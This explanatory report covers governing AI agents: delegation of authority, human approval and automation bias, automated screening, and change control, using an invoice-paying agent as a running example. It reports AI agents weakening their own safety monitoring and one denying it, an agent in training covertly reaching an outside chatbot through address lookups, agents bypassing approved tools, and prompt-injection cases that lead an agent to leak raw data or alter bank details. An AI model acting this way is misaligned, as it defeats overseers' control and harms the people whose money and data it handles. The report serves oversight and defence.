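In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring systems while carrying out tasks, and that one agent later denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

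### A delegation chain, link by link

Authority becomes harder to trace when an agent passes part of its work to another agent. Suppose the company gives the matching of documents to a separate sub-agent:

1. The finance manager authorises the assistant to pay overdue invoices of up to £10,000 from approved suppliers, into the bank accounts on file.
2. The assistant asks the invoice agent to clear this morning's overdue invoices. The agent now has authority over those invoices and no others.
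3. The invoice agent asks the sub-agent to compare Marlow's invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. The sub-agent needs to read three documents and has no reason to pay anyone.
4. The sub-agent requests the documents from the company's document store. The store should be able to trace the request back to the assistant and check that each party had the authority it passed on.

If $A$ stands for the set of things each party is entitled to do, the chain should satisfy

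$$A_{\text{sub-agent}} \subseteq A_{\text{agent}} \subseteq A_{\text{assistant}}$$

The symbol $\subseteq$ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. If authority could grow along the chain, people could get around any restriction by sending their requests through an agent. Narrowing the authority also limits the harm from prompt injection. Text planted in Marlow's delivery record would reach a sub-agent that can read three documents and can't move money. The sub-agent could still report a false match, and the invoice agent might pay because of it.

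South describes two ways to narrow authority along a chain. Both use tokens, pieces of data that a program presents to prove what it may access. In the first, the invoice agent asks a central server for a weaker token to give the sub-agent. The company keeps control of the rules and can cancel tokens more easily, but each request takes time. The second uses token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, which let the agent weaken a copy of its own token without contacting anyone. Whoever holds such a token has the authority, as with Hardy's capabilities. This suits large, changing groups of agents better, but cancellation remains largely unsolved. If the assistant withdraws the invoice agent's access, there is no clear way to immediately cancel the tokens the agent has already handed on.

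Chains of delegation that cross company boundaries are even harder to verify. If Marlow kept the delivery records on its own system, that system would have to verify a chain of people and programs from outside the company. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (2025) argues that outside parties must be able to verify who delegated authority to an agent and exactly how much they delegated.

### Fixed scopes and single-user logins

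Many online services handle delegation through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account. The user approves certain scopes, such as reading email or editing a calendar, and the application receives a token that covers them. South considers this adequate for an agent that uses one company's internal tools while its user waits for the result.

Scopes work less well for agents that choose their own steps, because the user has to approve the scopes before anyone knows what the agent will need. Broad scopes give the agent permissions it may never use, and narrow ones may stop it halfway through the task. IMDA notes that agents in complex settings need permissions that change with the task, the context and the risk.

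Scopes also leave out purpose. A scope for scheduling payments allows a payment to a fraudster's account as well as one to Marlow's confirmed account. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif notes that login tokens have no standard field for the actions an agent is authorised to perform, as distinct from the resources an application may access. The tokens identify the user, so a service has no standard way to distinguish between agents working under the same person's account.

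A further difficulty is that OAuth assumes a single user. In an example from South, a chief financial officer has an agent answer questions in a group chat. The agent works with the officer's permissions, so it can read salary data and may include it in an answer to people who are not entitled to see it. To be safe, the agent should use only what every member of the chat may see. If $P_i$ is the set of information open to member $i$, that is

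$$P_{\text{chat}} = P_1 \cap P_2 \cap \dots \cap P_n$$

where $\cap$ keeps only what the sets have in common. If the officer may see salaries, budgets and the published accounts, a manager may see budgets and the accounts, and a new recruit may see only the accounts, then the agent may use only the accounts. There is no standard method for applying this rule. Companies can build their own with more detailed access controls, but the result is complicated, and the answer changes whenever someone joins or leaves the chat.

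### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

An agent with its own identity does not need to impersonate a user. South recommends a token that names both the user who delegated the authority and the agent using it. The supplier system could then record that the invoice agent changed Marlow's bank details on behalf of the accounts assistant. IMDA wants each identity to be unique, cryptographically verifiable and linked to a user, a department or a supervising agent for accountability, although legal responsibility is a separate matter. It also recommends a central register of agents and their permissions, which would help an organisation find and remove those it no longer needs.

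An identity only establishes who is acting, so the invoice agent could have had a flawless one and still saved a fraudster's account number. Identities may also be of little use outside the system that issued them. Microsoft, Okta and other companies have developed identity products for agents, but South reported in October 2025 that these products could work together only to a limited extent. An agent that operates a web browser can bypass these identity systems altogether, because the website can hardly distinguish its clicks from the user's.

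Organisations can also issue credentials that expire quickly and cover a single task. IMDA recommends this and says authorisations should not normally be transferable. An agent that used a sub-agent would then have to obtain a separate credential for it instead of sharing its own.

Expiry times only crudely limit what a fast agent can do. South describes an advertising agent that could turn one instruction into hundreds of changes to campaigns and budgets within seconds, so even a credential that lasted a minute would allow a lot of damage. South suggests limiting the number of uses as well. A credential valid for five payments allows at most five, even if it is cancelled late. Short expiry times are also inconvenient for slow tasks. An agent that arranges equipment, accounts and benefits for a new employee may work for weeks, so it needs a lasting identity of its own, which is more valuable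 to a thief than a short-lived credential.

Someone also has to decide which permissions a task requires. South proposes that users approve a request in ordinary language, an AI system help translate it into precise rules, and conventional software enforce those rules. The enforcement would be dependable, but the AI system might mistranslate the request. If it took "clear the overdue invoices" to include updating bank details, the credential would permit a change that the company's rule forbids. If it left the updates out, the agent would have to ask for more access during the run, and a person would have to approve it.

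### Signed mandates and spending ceilings

When a user asks an agent to buy something, the instruction can become a signed record. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which South describes, uses two signed records, called mandates. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to buy 20 rolls of packing tape for no more than £200. A signed Intent Mandate records the request. The agent then finds a seller, and the manager approves that purchase by signing a Cart Mandate. If the manager has authorised the purchase in advance, the agent can generate the Cart Mandate itself, as long as the purchase precisely meets the conditions of the Intent Mandate. Anyone who later disputes the purchase can compare what the manager asked for with what the agent bought.

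The protection depends on the conditions, so an agent could spend £199 on tape too weak for the company's boxes and still have valid mandates throughout. The protocol also covers only commercial transactions, so it would not have prevented the change to the supplier file.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, applies a similar idea to its own payroll, according to a case study published by IMDA. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues the payroll agent a credential for that run alone. The credential specifies the employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates the government requires, the limits on expense claims, and a ceiling for the combined bank transfer, set at base salaries plus a margin.

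Salaries, identity numbers and bank details stay inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware, and the agent sees only reference codes. Every action the agent attempts goes through this environment, which blocks and logs anything outside the credential's limits. Planted text might therefore change what the agent tries to do, but it could not widen those limits.

A ceiling on the total won't catch every error. An inflated expense claim could get through if it was below the claim limit and within the margin. The case study gives no figures for errors or attempted attacks. Payroll is well suited to this kind of control because the company knows before each run whom it must pay and roughly how much.

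The company with the invoice agent could use part of the design. Each morning a manager could issue a credential listing the overdue invoices and, for each one, the bank account already on file. The agent could then pay most suppliers without further help. It could not pay Marlow, whose listed account had closed, until one clerk had phoned for the new details and another had confirmed them.

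## Approval: what a human sign-off covers

A manager who issues the payment agent's credential each morning approves a list of payments before the agent starts work. The company could instead have a clerk check each payment as the agent proposes it, or test the agent once and then let it run without further checks. All three count as approval, but the person signing knows different things in each case.

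### The system, the plan, the class and the single action

A person can approve four different things. For the invoice agent they might look like this:

| What the person approves | Example | What the sign-off certifies | What can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system | The finance manager accepts the agent for use after a trial | This version, with these tools and permissions, did well enough on the cases tested | New cases arrive, and the model, instructions or data may change |
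| A plan | The assistant reads the agent's proposed steps for the morning and agrees | The intended steps looked right, given what the agent knew then | The agent may learn something on the way, or depart from the plan |
| A class of actions | The manager lets the agent pay any invoice under £500 without asking | Actions of this kind are generally acceptable | A payment may fit the description and still be one the manager would have refused |
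| A single action | A clerk approves £8,400 to Marlow | This action looked acceptable on the information shown | The details may change before the payment goes out |

Companies release ordinary software by approving the whole system. This kind of approval covers the most actions but gives the least assurance about any one of them. Approval of a single action is the most specific, but it is only useful if the system carries out exactly what the person saw. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, therefore recommend tying each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient, and checking again if any of them changes. For a payment, that would include the account number.

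### Why approving each action is not enough

Kaptein and colleagues consider human approval a useful step that a governance system can call for. The system has to decide when to ask, what to show the reviewer and what a "yes" allows the agent to do next. Without those decisions, they argue, there are too many requests, the steps before a request may already contain a violation, and an attacker can lead an agent to the request through steps that look harmless.

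The number of requests grows quickly. Suppose a company has 40 agents, each makes 50 requests a day, and a reviewer needs two minutes for each:

$$40 \times 50 \times 2 = 4000 \text{ minutes} \approx 67 \text{ hours}$$

The company would need more than eight people, each reviewing for eight hours a day without a break. A single reviewer would have about 14 seconds per request. Passing on only one request in ten would cut the work to just under seven hours a day, but the company would need a way to rank actions by risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft made a similar proposal to the US government, under which only higher-impact or uncertain actions would go to a person. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated reviewers who become less reliable as requests pile up, and found that beyond a certain point, sending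 them more requests made the system less safe.

The invoice agent illustrates the second weakness. Suppose the company required approval for payments but not for edits to the supplier file. The clerk would see a request to pay Marlow Packaging £8,400, with a matching purchase order and delivery record. If the clerk checked the account number against the supplier file, it would match, because the agent had already changed the file.

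In an example from Hossain and colleagues, an attacker causes this deliberately. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the person reviewing the request can't tell from it that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

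Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better request would help. They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
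| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around what the action would cause | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of reorganising it is uncertain, since the estimate ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the reorganised version. Reviewers using even the best interface approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. At 33 seconds each, reviewing the 40 agents' requests would still take 18 hours a day. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which gave them reason to be alert, so a clerk who sees one bad request a month may do worse.

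### How people respond to permission prompts

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands in those prompts were probably safe, so we can't tell from the approval rate alone whether anybody read them. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, for a coding study without telling them its real subject. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

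The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The decline may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly see more of them. Anthropic published the result to support an automated replacement for the prompts. Still, the setting alone seems unlikely to explain such a low refusal rate for obviously dangerous commands.

Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions had Claude Code's actions all approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to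 watching and stepping in.

That may be true of some users, but interruptions are weak evidence that users are checking for safety. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may just reflect how long users took to change the setting.

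Users also write rules that exempt whole classes of commands from approval. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written at least one such rule. Many of the rules allowed any command that runs a Python program, which in practice allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data.

### Automation bias in reviewing an agent's work

People tend to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has usually been right. Researchers call this automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

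Reviewers can also miss errors while feeling confident. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the provided checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts. In 79% of the failed attempts, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

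Advanced programmers fixed 57% of these defects and beginners 17%, although one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. This supports IMDA's advice that approvers should have expertise in the work itself. That expertise may be hard to keep, because oversight erodes the skills it requires, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues.

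A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent's code had visibly failed in the previous task. They caught 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that remembering an earlier incident may not keep reviewers alert.

### Approving plans or standing rules instead of steps

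An approver who reviews a plan makes one decision instead of possibly dozens, and people seem to take plans more seriously than individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some developers must be rejecting safe plans because they prefer another design.

Reviewers also skim plans. In *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), ten software practitioners described how they review plans. Six skimmed, set themselves a time limit or passed straight through, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. The researchers then built a tool, also called Waypoint, that separates a plan's assumptions, decisions and acceptance tests so that a developer can comment on each. Sixteen developers used Waypoint and the ordinary planning mode of a commercial coding agent, and agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans unsupervised.

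The agents kept 31 of the 33 checkable commitments that developers had added to Waypoint plans, but only 11 of 18 in ordinary plans. The two sets of commitments differed, so the comparison is imperfect. Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18 minutes with Waypoint, compared with 8 minutes for an ordinary plan.

Approving a plan guarantees little about how an agent will carry it out. One developer wanted to avoid editing 83 places in the code separately and accepted a plan to route them all through a shared component. The agent built the component, used it in one place and edited the others individually. All 32 implementations passed the tests of the requested features, so those tests could not reveal the departure from the plan. Someone also needs to compare the finished work with the approved plan.

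*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested standing rules, which approve or forbid a class of actions in advance. In the experiment, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading recent bank transactions. One group was asked to approve every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

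People asked to approve each action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, people with a model's help blocked 54%, and people with standing rules blocked only 40%. The last group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, rather than settling the decision in advance with "allow" or "never", so most decisions came back to them anyway. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. That rate may be high partly because the strictest participants had chosen "never" and so received no request. But the overall result counts against the idea that people protect themselves better by writing their own rules.

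Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that users often had to choose between frequent permission prompts and automatic review that they could barely inspect or control.

### Sandboxes, expiring approvals and explanations

An organisation can avoid some approval requests by confining the agent where its mistakes do little harm. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, gave its staff coding agents in October 2025. It limited the agents at first to low-risk systems and allowed no connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. According to IMDA, staff still had too many requests to approve, so GovTech let staff run the agents in sandboxes built into the operating system, where an agent can execute some commands without approval.

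The case study gives no figures for the effect, but the reasoning is sound, because the sandbox limits the damage whether or not anyone is watching closely. A sandbox works only for tasks that can be done entirely inside it. The invoice agent could match documents and draft payments there, but it would need access to systems outside the sandbox to send a payment.

CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, can read files without approval. It needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval to run a shell command, an instruction typed to the operating system, is permanent for that command or project. Approval to run commands therefore outlasts approval to edit files, even though commands are more dangerous and a developer can usually reverse file edits.

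Tencent compensates with monitoring. If a developer has approved a command that fetches a page of documentation, and a later version of the command also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again. This treats the earlier approval as covering only the action the developer had in mind.

CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language. In Tencent's example, a dense line of code comes with a note that it will back up a database, compress the copy and leave the original unchanged. A reviewer who can't read the code can at least judge whether a backup makes sense. But the note is in the first person, which suggests that the agent writes it. An agent that has followed a planted instruction might describe a harmful command as a backup. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by building their summaries from a separate record of what the agent did. They warn that even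 these summaries could mislead reviewers if the record were wrong, so every claim should link to the evidence.

### Automated screening and refusal by default

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's alternative to permission prompts, a second model that reviews the agent's actions. Routine actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, skip this review. For the rest, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision, or the documents the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions. A quick check flags doubtful actions, and a slower one reconsiders them. If the model blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to a person.

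This screening blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, whereas testers refused 13.6% of them. It did somewhat worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than its user wanted. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

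The response to a flagged action matters as much as the accuracy of the screening. In Yan's experiment, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. A screen that only refers doubtful actions to a person is no more reliable than that person, but one that blocks them will also stop some legitimate work.

A company must also decide what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. IMDA recommends refusing by default if supervisors are unreachable, or if an agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers. For the invoice agent, that would mean paying Marlow a day late, which is easier to fix than paying a fraudster. Refusing by default blocks more legitimate work where information is often missing. Hossain and colleagues tested an automatic gate that blocked any action it could not assess, and when its records were incomplete,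 agents finished only 77% of their legitimate tasks.

### What a low override rate means

IMDA advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions, and how long they take to decide. A low override rate may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping, but attentive reviewers would also rarely override a good agent.

Let $d$ be the share of requests that a reviewer ought to refuse, $c$ the share of those that the reviewer does refuse, and $f$ the share of acceptable requests that the reviewer refuses by mistake. The override rate $r$ is then

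$$r = dc + (1-d)f$$

Suppose the override rate $r$ is 3% and reviewers never refuse an acceptable request, so $f$ is zero. It could be that 4% of requests are bad and reviewers catch three-quarters of them. It could also be that 20% are bad and reviewers catch 15% of them, about the rate among Anthropic's testers. Out of 2,000 requests a day, reviewers would let through 20 bad ones in the first case and 340 in the second.

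The company can tell the two cases apart by measuring $c$ directly. It could plant requests that reviewers should refuse, as Anthropic did, and make sure that approving one has no effect. The low override rate probably reflects a good agent if reviewers refuse 45 out of 60 planted requests, but not if they refuse only nine. The company could also have an independent expert review a random sample of approved requests, with the full record and plenty of time. In a sample of 200, the expert should find about two bad requests in the first case and about 35 in the second.

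Response times are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, so time distinguished success from failure much better than confidence did. But some of the extra time must have been spent fixing the defect. A fast decision may also be correct for a routine request, and reviewers who know they are being timed can simply wait before clicking. Still, if a reviewer approves a request in two seconds when the relevant log takes 30 seconds to read, that is good evidence that the reviewer did not read the log.

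Planted requests need to be rare, because reviewers who expect traps will look harder than usual. In some of them, the fault should lie in an earlier step. For the invoice agent, a tester could change a real supplier's bank details in a copy of the supplier file, with no record of a phone call, and then prepare a payment to that supplier. The payment form would look correct, so a clerk would have to check the history of the supplier's record to find a reason to refuse.

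## Change control: what counts as a change and who makes it

The finance manager approved the invoice agent after a trial, and that approval stays valid only if change control catches later changes to the agent. AI agents make change control harder because their behaviour can shift without anyone in the company requesting a change, and because they can alter the company's other systems faster than a review board can meet.

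### How an agent changes after approval

Change control usually begins with a ticket, a written request to alter a working system. When an agent changes, whether anyone files a ticket depends on which part changed.

| What changes | Who changes it | Would anyone normally raise a ticket? | Can behaviour shift without one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier | Yes, if the company decides when to move to a new version; no, if the supplier updates the model behind the same name | Yes |
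| Instructions | An employee | They should, because change control covers configuration and operating procedures, but rewording a sentence may not feel like a software change | Yes, if staff can save an edit without one |
| Tools | A developer, or an outside company that runs the tool | Usually for a new tool, which needs a connection and permissions; rarely when an outside company alters an existing one | Yes |
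| Memory and documents | The agent, and anyone who adds to what it reads | No | Yes, after any run |

A company normally has to install a new version of conventional software, so it knows when to raise a ticket. A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, so an update can take effect without the company doing anything. Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems*, call this dependency drift, where a prompt that worked reliably may produce different behaviour after the supplier updates the model or its safety policy. Many suppliers offer dated versions that stay fixed, but a company can use one only until the supplier withdraws it.

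Edits to instructions are easier to see, but their effects are easy to underestimate. Suppose someone adds a sentence telling the invoice agent to sort out failed payments without bothering the accounts staff. The code, tools and permissions stay the same, but the agent is now more likely to replace a supplier's bank details based on an email. Hydari and colleagues also describe how teams add one instruction after another, such as "do not promise refunds", until nobody can safely edit the prompt. They recommend moving some of these rules into ordinary code, where a tester can check them.

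Memory can change an agent without anybody editing it. An assistant might tell the invoice agent that one supplier's new account needs no phone call because a clerk has already made it. If the agent saves this as "phone calls are not needed for new accounts", it may apply the rule to Marlow a month later. New documents can have a similar effect. In a case study published by IMDA, the Singapore company Cyber Sierra found that its agent for completing security questionnaires gave inaccurate answers when its files included expired versions of a document. The team fixed this by organising the files so that the agent received only current documents, rather than by trying to make it better at spotting old ones.

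An agent that can run code may add a tool for itself. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a small program to send emails, bypassing the email tool that the company controls. The company's list of approved tools would not change.

### Fingerprinting an agent's definition

Hydari and colleagues recommend a registry that records the versions of a company's agents, prompts and tools. A company can check that the running agent matches its registry entry by computing a fingerprint of the agent's definition:

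$$h = H(\text{model name},\ \text{instructions},\ \text{tool descriptions},\ \text{permissions})$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short string of characters, the fingerprint $h$. Changing a single comma in the instructions produces a different fingerprint. The company stores $h$ when it approves the agent. Before each run, a program outside the agent recomputes the fingerprint and starts the agent only if it matches the stored one. Whoever added the sentence about failed payments would have to register the agent again, which gives a reviewer the chance to read the edit even if no employee recognised that a change of wording needs a ticket.

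If the supplier replaces a hosted model but keeps its name, the fingerprint $h$ stays the same, because the company has only the name. To detect the change, the company would need separate evidence of which model the supplier was running, such as a signed statement from an independent source.

Memory poses a different problem. If the company leaves it out of the fingerprint $h$, the agent's behaviour can drift while $h$ stays constant. If the company includes it, $h$ changes after almost every run, and reviewers who must re-register an agent every day will soon do so without reading anything. A workable compromise is to keep lasting rules in a file the agent can read but not edit, include that file in the fingerprint, and clear the rest of the memory between tasks. The agent then loses some of the benefit of learning from earlier work.

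Even a fingerprint of an agent's whole memory would miss some changes. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, an agent had saved a link to rules that a researcher then edited. The agent's memory stayed the same because it held only the link.

### Review triggers and risk classes

IMDA advises organisations to define in advance what will trigger a review, and lists four kinds of trigger: technical changes such as a model update or a modified tool, changes in the business or the subject the agent deals with, unusual or worsening performance, and new legal requirements. The performance trigger is particularly useful for agents because it works even when nobody knows what has changed. If the invoice agent edited bank details in one of 200 runs last month and six of 200 this month, the company should investigate whether or not the supplier has announced an update.

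IMDA also suggests matching the review to the risk. Minor changes, such as prompt refinements, could get a lighter review. Material changes, such as a model update or an adjustment to the agent's autonomy, might need a full governance review. Critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions might need an immediate new risk assessment.

The example of prompt refinements is hard to reconcile with Rabanser and colleagues' results for paraphrased instructions, and Hydari and colleagues argue that small wording changes can have large effects on behaviour. The sentence about failed payments would pass as a refinement, but it increases the agent's autonomy, which IMDA treats as material. IMDA also warns that small modifications can have larger effects as a system becomes more complex. Classifying an edit by its effect on the agent's actions would be safer than classifying it by the part of the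 agent it changes, but someone has to test for that effect.

### Regression tests on recorded runs

A regression test repeats earlier cases after a change to check whether anything that used to work has broken. Hydari and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed, versioned set of critical requests and awkward cases. After each change, automated checks and reviewers score the agent on whether it completes the task, follows policy and stays faithful to the evidence. The company releases the change only if the scores stay within set limits. When a case fails, the testers compare the agent's steps before and after the change.

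Comparing the steps each version takes can show differences that a score for the result would miss. Marlow's invoice should be one of the test cases. The old version of the agent might ask the assistant about the closed account and pay the £8,400 after a clerk supplies confirmed details, while the new version might edit the supplier file itself and pay the same amount.

Rare errors need many runs to find. If a change introduces an error with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

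$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose the company has 60 recorded cases and the error occurs in one run out of 200. Running each case once gives about a 26% chance of seeing the error. Running each case five times (300 runs) raises the chance to about 78%.

Replaying old runs works only while the new version makes the same requests as the old one, because a recording contains only the answers that tools gave to those requests. If the new version searches for something else, testers need simulated tools, or a copy of the company's systems, that can respond to steps nobody anticipated.

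A company that tests only when someone raises a ticket will miss unannounced updates, so it also needs to test on a schedule. IMDA recommends continued testing after deployment partly for this reason. Hydari and colleagues count the repeated testing as part of a "stochastic tax", the recurring cost of keeping an agent's behaviour within acceptable bounds, and suggest calculating it per completed transaction. Linking agents together can raise the cost. One of the three researchers observed an insurance workflow in which separate agents for car, home and life policies worked in sequence, so a change to one step could mean retesting the whole chain. The paper gives no measurements of the extra testing.

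Ant International, a payments company in another of IMDA's case studies, is trying a design that brings agents closer to conventional change control. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a program proposes a written procedure for it. Compliance officers and other specialists can read and edit the procedure. Once the user confirms it, the program turns it into code that the company can run repeatedly. Changing the steps then means changing the document and its code, and a reviewer can compare two versions of each. The code may still call a language model to check its work, and that model's answers can vary.

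### Staged release, rollback and OpenAI's reviews

Because tests will miss some faults, IMDA recommends releasing agents gradually, by limiting who may use them, which tools they have or which systems they can reach. GovTech gave coding agents to its own employees first because it could train them. During that phase it built central logging and tested its safeguards with simulated attacks. In mid-2026 it was starting to extend the agents to developers in other government agencies, with vendors and contractors to follow. It planned to add connections to outside tools one at a time, starting with the design program Figma.

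A staged release is most useful if the company can return to the earlier version. Restoring old instructions takes minutes, but the company would also have to restore the agent's memory from before the change, and it can't restore a model that the supplier has withdrawn. Rolling back the agent doesn't recover a payment it has already sent.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November 2026, applies a staged process to the models themselves. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese news report on the document, a model goes through three stages, and both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next:

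1. In research, OpenAI trains and tests the model without internet access and relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust the model's training to prevent harm.
2. In internal deployment, staff use the model for real work. It can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its infrastructure. Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model evades security restrictions, and replays records of earlier coding work to measure how it tends to behave.
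3. In external deployment, customers use the model. OpenAI first runs more tests, including some by outside organisations for its most capable models, and re-examines the alerts that monitoring produced while staff were using it.

The review treats wider access as a change even if the model is the same. Other companies could adopt that rule even if they don't build models. When the invoice agent moves from drafting payments to scheduling them, its instructions for matching invoices stay the same, but a mistake that a clerk would have corrected in a draft can now send money to the wrong account.

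OpenAI oversees these reviews itself. An internal safety group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises the process. OpenAI says it will pause training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. Its reviews can't cover the instructions, tools and memory that a customer adds later, so the customer still has to test the complete agent.

An organisation also needs to be able to stop an agent during any of these stages. OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if researchers have not built a stop function into their programs. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job stopped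 only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it found the cause and added two independent barriers.

### Standard, normal and emergency changes

An agent that has been approved and not altered since can still change the systems around it. ITIL, a widely used set of guidance on running IT services, divides changes into three types. A standard change is routine and low-risk, and follows a procedure the organisation has approved in advance. A normal change needs its own assessment and authorisation, from a board or a manager depending on the risk. An emergency change, such as a fix for a failed payment system, can't wait for the usual process, so a smaller group authorises it quickly and the records may follow later.

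Agents can make standard changes at full speed because the board approves the procedure once, and an agent can then follow it a thousand times in a day. Problems arise when the agent departs from the procedure or meets a case the procedure does not cover.

These categories help to classify the invoice agent's edit, even though few companies send updates to supplier records through an IT change board. When a clerk phones Marlow and a second clerk confirms the new account, the update is effectively a standard change, because the company has approved that procedure in advance. The agent skipped both steps when it replaced the bank details, so its edit fell outside the advance approval and needed individual authorisation as a normal change. It was not an emergency, because waiting would only have made a payment late.

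Hydari and colleagues reach a similar result with a traffic-light scheme. Green actions, such as sorting support tickets, are reversible and have little impact, so the agent may take them alone. Yellow actions include scheduling supplier payments within registered limits on the amount and the supplier's identity. Red actions, which need a person's authorisation by default, include changing central business records, such as those holding suppliers' account details. The invoice agent's payment was yellow and its edit to the supplier file was red. The identity limit on payments depends on controlling edits to that file, because checking a supplier against the file gives no protection if the agent has just changed it.

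Agents could also abuse the emergency category. An agent repairing an outage has a reason to treat every step as urgent, and a fraudulent email that stresses urgency, as many do, could lead an agent to do the same. A person, or a fixed rule that the agent can't alter, should therefore decide when emergency procedures apply.

### Software teams had already moved away from boards

Before AI agents arrived, many software teams had replaced review-board approval with automated tests and peer review, in which a colleague reads a change before release. Some released changes many times a day. The complaint that agents make changes faster than boards can review them therefore applies only where boards were still reviewing most changes.

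DORA, a research programme on software delivery that now belongs to Google, found little sign that outside approval made releases safer. *Accelerate* (2018), a book on this research by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reports that teams needing approval from a manager or board outside the team took longer to deliver changes, released less often and recovered more slowly from failures. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' changes. DORA's 2019 report found that organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

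These findings are correlations from surveys in which people described their own organisations, and some organisations may have introduced boards because their releases kept failing. The surveys concerned human teams releasing software, so they provide no direct evidence about agents editing supplier records. The findings still weaken the case for sending every agent action to a board, which would add delay for a benefit that DORA could not find even among human teams.

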